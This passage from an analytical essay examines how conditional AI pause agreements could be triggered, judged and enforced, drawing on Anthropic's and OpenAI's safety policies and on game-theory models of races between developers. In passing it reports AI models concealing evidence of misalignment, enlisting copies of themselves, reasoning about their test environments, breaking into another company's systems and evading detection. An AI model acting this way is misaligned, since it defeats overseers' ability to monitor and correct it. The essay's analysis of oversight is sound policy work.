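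That standard is hard to apply because outsiders keep improving the software. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, in The Next Web, reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level. A model could therefore meet the standard months after its release without further training. The contract would have to specify whose harness counts, which set of games, how much reasoning effort, and who publishes the official result. The choice of publisher matters because Fortune found, according to The Next Web, that OpenAI had altered five of the figures in its launch post after publishing it.

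Even an undisputed 99.9 percent might not justify a pause. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI. Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels, but people still had to interpret what crossing this apparent dividing line meant.

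### Signs that have already appeared

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short LessWrong post, uses this experience to argue for pausing now. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 that would have required a pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act on its own. The post argues that AI models have now done all of these things or come close, so companies should behave as if they had made the commitment. It says they should pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

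Yudkowsky and Soares recall people saying, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened, and they think the world more or less shrugged. *The Lemoine Effect*, from their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers an explanation. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others correctly dismiss it, and it is then hard to raise again even when the technology has advanced enough to justify it. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's models was sentient.

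The reply is that the signs turned out to be weaker evidence than people expected. Many appeared in contrived laboratory tests, in models too weak to do much harm, and some may have been role-play. Suppose someone in 2020 thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI was on a dangerous course, and that deception in a laboratory would be ten times as likely if it was. Seeing the deception should have raised that estimate to about 53 percent. If harmless models turn out to deceive people almost as often, making deception only one and a half times as likely if AI is on a dangerous course, the estimate should rise to just 14 percent.

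That can be an honest correction, but a developer trying to escape a promise whose trigger had just fired would say the same thing. The two are easier to tell apart if the correction rests on separate evidence, such as tests on older models that everyone accepts are harmless. A contract could also let a neutral body revise the trigger on fixed dates, and could forbid changes once a test has begun.

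The retroactive argument has its own weakness, because nobody made the promise and no critic gave up anything in return. A writer looking back can choose the signs that have appeared and leave out those that have not. The imagined commitment also specifies X without Y, and a pause that lasts until researchers agree might never end. The post answers part of this by saying that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, not only when it definitely is. This reasonably supports a cautious policy, but it doesn't show that the developers owe anyone a pause.

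Bad behaviour is also an awkward trigger because a drop in incidents could mean that models have learned to avoid detection. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol's misconduct was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, but under a contract that counted incidents, the drop would count as an improvement.

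### Pausing now or pausing later

People who want a pause disagree about whether to attach it to a trigger. Supporters of a conditional pause argue that it can win far more support, because most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system and because no company has to give up what it is already doing. They add that a later pause gives safety researchers time to work with more powerful models. Supporters of an immediate pause reply that theirs is simpler to explain and harder to game. They also think it is reckless to plan to stop just before AI becomes too dangerous when nobody knows exactly where that point is.

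The choice of trigger depends largely on whether a model could become dangerous before setting it off. Some supporters of a conditional pause argued in 2023 that it almost certainly could not. They proposed pausing once a model passed ten of the twelve tasks that METR, then called ARC Evals, used to test for self-copying, and thought a model would manage this well before it could fool its testers. METR's findings on Sol make that order less certain. OpenAI had reported that Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment (goals that differ from its makers'), and METR saw Sol reason about the test environment. Neither finding shows that Sol hid an ability, and METR still regards limited capability as the more important safeguard for current models.

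An immediate pause can't be part of a bet, because it doesn't depend on how anything turns out. A developer who thinks the danger is remote would expect to bear the full burden of the pause, and would need an equally large concession in return.

In late 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a conditional commitment for states in TIME. Countries that signed its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control, and they would have a reason to check on each other. Public AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, would decide what counts as "too close". Countries could therefore sign without agreeing on the threshold, but they would have to argue over it later, and perhaps over who runs the institutes.

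The treaty would let a developer continue with general-purpose AI if it could show that the risk of losing control was below a level such as 0.002 percent a year (one failure in 50,000 years), the standard the proposal takes from nuclear reactors. A regulator relying only on a clean record would need about 150,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk was that low. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of its parts, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost all general-purpose AI development once it applied.

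### Thresholds measured in time

A trigger can also depend on how long it would take someone to reach a dangerous capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond if it tried to build one. An AI agreement could set its limit so that a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would still need two or three years to reach a dangerous capability. The margin is generous because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and governments may need a full year to act.

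The time left before AI becomes dangerous matters more than the remaining gap in capability, because AI speeds up its own development. Suppose it takes 12 months to get from 60 to 80 percent of the way to danger, but only six months to cover the rest. A limit at 80 percent would then leave only six months, compared with 18 months for a limit at 60 percent. Governments could also lengthen this time by restricting the number of advanced chips that anyone may hold, which would let them permit a more capable model with the same margin. If existing models were already too close to danger, the agreement might require companies to destroy them, and it would then lose the political advantage of requiring no immediate sacrifice.

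This approach gives the earliest trigger, but also the one that is hardest to observe. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, and physicists could estimate from those figures how quickly Iran could produce a bomb. No such calculation exists for AI. LeCun would presumably say that the time to danger is very long, while a worried critic might say it is under a year. They would again be arguing about the forecasts that the bargain was supposed to set aside.

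The two sides could avoid this by converting time into things they can count when they sign. The agreement might specify a number of chips and a list of permitted models, with a schedule for tightening both if somebody published a more efficient training method. They would still have to negotiate the schedule, but only once.

### Who decides whether it has happened

The two sides may disagree about whether the trigger has fired, no matter how carefully they write it. A fixed benchmark is cheap and quick, and each side can see in advance what will count. It works best for something narrow that nobody has a reason to manipulate. But Sol and Astra show how much can depend on details that the two sides might not think to specify. A benchmark can also stop being informative long before the contract ends.

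An expert panel can rule on cases that nobody foresaw. Marcus and Brundage chose one for their bet. A panel could have decided that Astra's 99.9 percent on puzzle games was not the capability the two sides had in mind. But its members will probably have public views on AI, so each camp will try to appoint allies. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, and a panel without a deadline can postpone an unwelcome answer. One remedy is for each side to name one member and for those two to choose a third, with a majority decision due within 30 days.

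A named auditor has more expertise and can look inside the company, though access usually comes with conditions. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of this review, which it understood to be about confidential information. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In a bargain, the critic should insist on the auditor's right to publish a plain yes or no without the company's consent, and should ask who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it.

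A prediction market, where people trade on whether an event will happen, could give an earlier warning than any of these. The contract might impose a precaution when traders put the chance of a positive audit within a year above 50 percent. The market would still need a benchmark, panel or auditor to settle the bets. A market with little money in it would also be easy to manipulate. If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, the company could rationally lose $20 million on bets that kept the market's estimate below 50 percent.

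The methods work better together. A benchmark could start the process, because it is cheap enough to run on every new model. An auditor would then run a harder test, and a panel would hear any dispute about the result. The outcome may still be inconclusive, as it was for Sol's time horizon, so the contract needs a provision for that case.

Suppose a full pause would cost the developer 100, and the developer gives a clear positive result a 3 percent chance and an inconclusive one a 20 percent chance. If an inconclusive result triggers the pause as well, the developer's expected cost rises from 3 to 23, and it will want a much larger concession from the critic. If an inconclusive result triggers nothing, the developer has a reason to make the tests hard to interpret. A one-month hold while the auditor tries again, costing 5, would add only 1 to the expected cost and give the developer a reason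 to help the auditor get a clear answer.

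## Whether the losing side will keep its promise

Suppose the auditor runs the harder test, gets a clear result and announces that the model can copy itself. The company in the imagined bargain now owes the critic a pause. This was easy to promise when the company thought it would never have to pause, but pausing would now be expensive, and the critic gave up his campaign long ago.

### A promise, a trigger and a choice

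The bargain is a game with three steps. The company promises a pause in return for the end of the campaign, the trigger then occurs or doesn't, and if it occurs the company chooses whether to pause. We can predict the result by working backward from the last step. In the earlier example, the company loses 100 by pausing and gains 10 from the critic's concession. By the last step it already has the 10, so it compares the 100 only with what it would lose by breaking its promise. If it would lose less than 100, it doesn't pause.

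The critic can work this out before he signs. He would concede up to 30 for a promise he fully trusted. If he thinks the company will keep its word with probability k, he will concede at most 30k, so a concession worth 10 makes sense only if k is above one third. If the company faces no penalty for breaking its promise, he should offer nothing. A company that intends to pause then loses the deal too, because the critic can't tell it apart from one that doesn't.

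A sincere company should therefore want a penalty for breaking its promise. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to choose later. He observed that the legal right to be sued lets corporations make promises that others will rely on, such as a promise to repay a loan. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can secure his release by confessing to a crime, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he talks.

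Opposed forecasts make a penalty easier to accept. A company that sees a 3 percent chance of the trigger occurring, and intends to pause if it does, expects to pay the penalty only if a ruling is mistaken. The size of the penalty is harder to settle because the cost of pausing may grow. A penalty of 150 is enough to make pausing the better choice if the pause costs 100, but far too little if AI has become ten times more valuable and the pause costs 1,000. A share of the company's revenue would keep pace with that growth better than a fixed sum.

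Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning planner can have good reason to break a promise. In one example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams there. If people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the best thing the government can do, and people who foresee this build anyway. An AI company's promise to pause could fail in the same way. If investors and customers expect the company to break it, investors will pay for new data centres and customers will build their businesses on its models. By the time the trigger occurs, a pause will hurt many more people than it would have if they had believed the promise.

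The critic's promise is no more reliable. Under the original bargain, he stops campaigning if the trigger has not occurred by the end of 2029. By then he may think the danger is still coming, and he would lose little money by continuing to campaign. A company that foresees this will offer less in return for his promise.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability levels and the safeguards each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind.

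The company could always revise the policy, and it did so repeatedly.

| Version | Change to the promise |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic pledges to pause if safeguards fall behind, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-copying now leads to more tests instead of stricter safeguards, and the exception covers less careful rivals |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The current security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders |
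| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws the general pause pledge |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic adds that it may pause in cases the policy does not list |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic narrows the threshold for automated AI research |

The change in October 2024 would have broken the imagined bargain by removing the trigger it depended on. Anthropic had decided that the level of self-copying ability it first considered did not require the next set of safeguards. That may well have been right, but a critic who had ended his campaign in return for that trigger would have lost it without having any say.

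Anthropic also widened its exception for rivals. Williams and Freund compare the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They note that the 2023 exception covered cases such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did, it would have to argue to the US government for regulation.

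Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises some measures whatever others do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The stricter old promises became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have shown that their safeguards are strong. In place of the general pledge, it publishes a list of public safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

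Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the security the company might later need was impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was part of the reason.

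Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the required security by then without something like a pause, potentially for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

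His account is evidence against simply raising the penalty for a broken promise. If the company itself decides whether the trigger has occurred, a heavier penalty gives it more reason to pause after declaring the trigger, but also more reason never to declare it.

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic would not have paused, but objected to how it had presented the pledge. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses. In 2023 Evan Hubinger had scolded a reader for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Mowshowitz collects these exchanges in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argues that people relied on the promise, for instance when deciding whether to support the company. He thinks it was better to withdraw the pledge openly than to break it quietly later,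 but that Anthropic should still lose some trust. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it.

Karnofsky replies that a voluntary, unilateral pause was never a core goal of such policies, but he concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund, who had already thought a pause unlikely, came to see the open change as better than keeping a pledge the company would not honour. They also thought it better than using the exception, which would have given the company a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. But they worry that other developers will drop their pledges without offering anything in return.

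Anthropic withdrew its promise before the last step of the game, once it could see what it might have to give up to keep it, so strictly it did not break its word at that step. For a critic who had made concessions in exchange for the promise, the result would be much the same. The policy did change the company's behaviour where complying was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including software that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes its models would be easier to misuse without something like the policy. He is not a neutral witness, but he also says he is unsure whether the effort was worth it.

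### OpenAI and the Critical level

OpenAI made a similar promise in December 2023. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* scored each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or below, and had to stop developing a model if safeguards could not bring its risk below critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium levels and defined the remaining two, High and Critical, by what a model can do. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards and controls. It said it had no model at that level and expected to update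 the framework before it did.

The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

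The condition for the promise was met in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it placed Astra at that level, the first of its models to reach it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser.

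| Step | What the 2025 framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the level | An internal group judges all the evidence | It declared Astra Critical |
| Stop work | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | It paused some training for two weeks, then continued smaller work under stricter controls |
| Resume | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development | It restarted a large training run on 28 August, under new requirements |
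| Release | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and limited access to its advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring the level at all, since Karnofsky's account suggests that the temptation not to is strong. But it did so four days after restarting the large run, when it already believed the safeguards were good enough for release. By then it had much less to lose from the admission than it would have had in early August.

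The halt was only partial. OpenAI could say that the duty to halt began when it confirmed that the model was Critical, and that it had the safeguards by then. On that reading, a company can keep working on a model that may well be Critical until it finishes checking, which makes the promise weak when it matters most. The two-week pause is also poor evidence that the framework worked, because OpenAI attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

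*Path to Astra* describes the new protections in some detail. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other safeguards are meant to catch what the model lets through. In a simulated test, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures. The post does not set out a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to check the next model, and it does not mention the framework update that OpenAI had expected to make first.

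OpenAI amended its promise in 2025. In 2026, on the fairest reading, it kept part of the promise and reinterpreted the rest. It slowed down, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access, but it also interpreted "halt" as allowing smaller work to continue, and it alone decided when to resume. It justified the release by citing its safeguards rather than the clause on rivals, which suggests that it wanted the public to see the promise as kept. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no leading company would slow down significantly because of such a policy, and a two-week slowdown hardly refutes that prediction.

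### What companies promised governments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made a similar promise to governments. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreed that before the next summit, in France in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the document contained no penalty for breaking the commitments.

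Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind by early 2026. This is good evidence that public pledges can get companies to write policies, but much weaker evidence that a company will stop work. Anthropic's admission that it cannot follow its stricter recommendations on its own fits poorly with what it signed in Seoul.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge made at the Seoul summit, which the British government had helped to organise. They objected that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was fulfilling its commitments, and no institution had the power to decide who was right.

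The White House had obtained an earlier set of voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and the number of signatories eventually grew to 16. The commitments included outside testing, labels for AI-generated content and protection of model weights. A year after the first seven signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done and found some progress but large gaps.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues checked this more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

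A company scores zero on that measure if it disclosed nothing the researchers could credit, though it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scores show that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its word. That is almost as damaging to a bargain as a breach, because a penalty works only if somebody can establish that it is due. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

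### What could make a promise bind

| Means | Who acts on a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator or prosecutor | Fines may be small, and legislators can change the law |
| Contract | The other party, through a court | The critic's loss is hard to price, and a case can take years |
| Money in escrow | Whoever holds the money | It can tie up more value than the promise is worth |
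| Outside auditor | Nobody, unless the parties add another means | An auditor can expose a breach but not punish it |
| Reputation | Customers, staff and future partners | The damage may be small beside the cost of a pause |

A statute can require a company to follow its own published policy. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. A company that would lose $1 billion from a pause would rather pay the fine. The law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so a pledge in its main policy may have no legal force.

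If a company signed a contract with a critic, the critic could sue if the company broke its promise. But courts usually award money for a loss, and nobody knows how much a critic loses when a company fails to pause. The two sides could agree on a sum in advance, though in many countries a judge may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. A court could also order the company to pause, but an order issued a year after the trigger may be too late. And because the signatories control the contract, the critic could later accept a payment to release the company, even though the public would bear the risk.

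Putting the money in escrow avoids most of the delay. A neutral agent holds it until the parties meet agreed conditions, and pays out as soon as the auditor reports a breach. But to deter a company from skipping a $1 billion pause, the deposit has to be about $1 billion. If the money earns 4 percent in escrow and would have earned 15 percent in the business, the company loses $110 million a year. That is far more than the $30 million it expects the pause itself to cost, since it gives the trigger a 3 percent chance.

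The company could instead pledge newly issued shares of its own, which the agent would sell after a breach. This ties up no cash, and the penalty grows if AI makes the company more valuable. The proceeds should go to neither side, because a critic who would receive them would have a reason to allege a breach.

Every other way of holding the losing side to its promise depends on someone like an outside auditor, though auditors don't punish anyone themselves. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. Reviewers may then publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has also been able to demand a review and has had to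 approve the reviewer, which makes it harder for managers to pick a friendly one. But reviewers can't stop a model, and the separate yearly compliance check covers procedure, not whether decisions were sound.

Companies keep today's pledges mainly to protect their reputations. Karnofsky argues that fear of embarrassment and poor performance reviews can drive a lot of safety work, and the 2025 safeguards are evidence for his view. This pressure works best when a company can reach the goal without giving up too much. Anthropic lost trust among people who follow AI safety closely when it withdrew its pledge, but it evidently preferred that loss to the risk of a long pause. Yudkowsky said he had never had any confidence in the policy, so the withdrawal could do little to lower his opinion of the company.

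### The automatic cuts of 2011

In 2011 the US Congress tried to bind two opposed parties with a trigger that both would hate. Republicans refused to raise the limit on government borrowing without spending cuts, and Democrats would not accept a deal that only cut social programmes. The Budget Control Act let borrowing rise and asked a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans to find further savings. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years, automatic cuts of that size would begin in January 2013. Half would come from defence, which Republicans most wanted to protect, and half from other programmes, many of which Democrats valued.

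The threat was supposed to force a compromise, but the committee gave up in November 2011. President Obama promised to veto any attempt to simply cancel the cuts. Congress delayed them by two months and shrank the first round, but they took effect on 1 March 2013 and removed about $85 billion from that year's budget.

The trigger took effect automatically because the cuts were already law, and stopping them required both houses and the president to agree on something else. In the imagined AI bargain, by contrast, the training run continues if the company does nothing after the trigger. A government could reverse this default by issuing a licence for large training runs that lapses when an auditor reports the trigger, so that the company would need a new decision to continue.

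In December 2013 Congress raised the spending limits it had set for the next two years by about $63 billion, and it raised the limits again in 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2018 deal alone added nearly $300 billion over two years. Each time, enough members of both parties wanted relief, and the Act could not bind a later Congress. Some cuts survived, including a 2 percent cut to Medicare payments that Congress extended to help pay for increases elsewhere.

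Congress could revise an AI statute in the same way, perhaps sooner. It could loosen the budget cuts only if both parties agreed, because each could block the other. A critic of AI has no vote in Congress. If the company and a majority of legislators wanted to escape a pause, he could only campaign against them, which he would have promised not to do.

### Room to revise

It would be foolish to forbid all revision. Karnofsky argues that a binding promise about a fast-changing technology can force a company to spend effort on the wrong protections, or to follow the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense. He now thinks good binding commitments are harder to write than he had assumed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research supports his view. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of past AI progress into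 one. The July 2026 version had to address a case the earlier wording had missed, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but everything else slows it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. That decision is reasonable, but it also makes the trigger less likely to fire, and a critic might have decided otherwise.

The objection to letting a company revise its promise to pause is that the company makes the decision alone. Suppose the trigger fires in 100 cases, and in 20 of them new knowledge shows that a pause is pointless. A rigid promise would impose all 100 pauses, including the 20 useless ones. A promise the company can revise freely may produce no pauses at all, because the company can claim every time that circumstances have changed. A neutral panel that is right nine times in ten would keep 72 of the 80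 useful pauses and impose only 2 useless ones.

Both sides give up some control to such a panel, but it addresses Karnofsky's worry without letting the company decide. The panel could approve a change only if it found that the new terms protected the public at least as well as the old ones. A change that the company proposes after the trigger should face a stricter test, since by then the company knows what it would lose from the pause. The pause would also have to stay in force while the panel deliberates. Otherwise the company could avoid it by asking for a review and training the model in the meantime.

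## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

The company in the imagined bargain might still refuse to stop while its competitors continue, even if it had a strict auditor and a large deposit in escrow and fully intended to pause. METR's suggested exception and Anthropic's current policy both allow this. A critic who wants a pause that holds despite competition therefore needs the rivals to stop too, and each rival will want some assurance that the others will stop before it does so itself.

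### Two versions of the race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause or race before knowing what the other will do. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the illustrative numbers below for a race between two governments, but the same reasoning works for companies. Survival is worth 1, and control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. A lone racer gets all of that control, and otherwise each side gets half. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

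| Payoff to this developer | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

For example, a developer that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gets more by racing whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Now suppose that one racer is as dangerous as two, so that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent in either case.

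| Payoff to this developer | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| It races | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The race has become a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. A developer now does better to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. With these numbers, it should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will.

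Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how likely a lone racer is to lose control of what it builds. If Gan's other figures stay the same, it becomes a stag hunt at 34 percent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. But it also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who accepts that comparison should see a stag hunt, because nobody gains from being the only one to start such a reaction.

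A promise to stop if the others stop helps in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still gain by breaking it, so the promise needs inspectors and a penalty. In the stag hunt, neither gains by breaking it while the other keeps it, so each mainly needs to believe the other will keep it.

Developers may also disagree about which game they are playing. If one thinks a lone racer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks the chance is 40 percent, the first will race whatever the other does. The second can foresee this and will race too, so one confident developer is enough to prevent a pause.

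### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the tables, each side makes one decision, whereas a real company can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to what its rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms' maximum. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk can rise as the firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

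Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both race, profits grow at α − β a year. If both pace, moving along the threshold together, profits grow at only g(α − β), but the firms run no risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the hazard, or yearly rate of disaster, is the same however far AI has gone past the threshold. Both firms then prefer joint pacing to joint racing when

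hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

With α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and g = 0.5, profits grow at 0.20 a year under racing and 0.10 under pacing. Pacing lowers growth by 0.10 a year, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 0.10 a year, roughly a one-in-ten annual chance of disaster. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured their real values.

Both firms may prefer joint pacing, but it is an equilibrium only if neither can gain by departing from it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both sides prefer a joint pause, yet neither will stick to it. Fudenberg and Koh's basic model avoids this problem because each firm sees the other's every move and can respond at once. Speeding up starts a race without gaining a lead, so a firm that prefers pacing to racing has no reason to do it. Pacing therefore becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard at which both firms start to prefer it.

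Racing can also remain an equilibrium. If its rival will race regardless, a firm that gives up a year's progress loses 0.5 in the model's measure of profit and reduces its accumulated risk by at most the hazard divided by (1 − g). At a hazard of 0.15 that reduction is at most 0.30, so the firm keeps racing. A firm with a small lead would gain by slowing temporarily against a rival that never slows only if the hazard were above (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year.

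The table applies this to four hazards, assuming that the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. It gives the value of each path in years of current profit. The last column shows how long firms could hide their progress before pacing became unworkable.

| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria if progress is visible | Longest concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only | None |
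| 0.11 | 4.8 | 5 | Racing or pacing | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing or pacing | 22 months |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 5 | Pacing only | No limit |

Concealment matters because a company's best internal system may be well ahead of the one it sells. In an extension of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a new system. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival responds, and keeps it during the race that follows. At a hazard of 0.11, both firms still prefer pacing, but each would cheat if progress stayed hidden for more than four months. Any concealment also makes joint racing an equilibrium at every level of hazard, though under a looser definition of equilibrium than the one in the table. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator who works inside the company.

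When both outcomes are possible, slowing down alone may not be enough to move the firms from one to the other. In an example with different inputs, Fudenberg and Koh give one firm a small lead over a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by first slowing until the rival catches up. A leader that cared even slightly about the harm to other people might accept this loss of about 1.5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh leave such motives out of their model, but say that including them would make pacing easier.

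The firms may also start too late. If AI is already beyond the safety threshold, they have to stand still until safety catches up, and the risk continues while they wait. At a hazard of 0.15, they would rather race than stand still for more than about a year. At 0.30, the limit is about 2.3 years. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, although companies could put more of their money and staff into safety work.

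### Firms that disagree about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same estimate of the hazard. If one firm instead puts it at 0.15 and the other at 0.05, the first prefers pacing, but the second expects 6.7 years of profit from racing and only 5 from pacing. Because the second firm can race whatever its rival does, it will break any pacing agreement that offers it nothing more.

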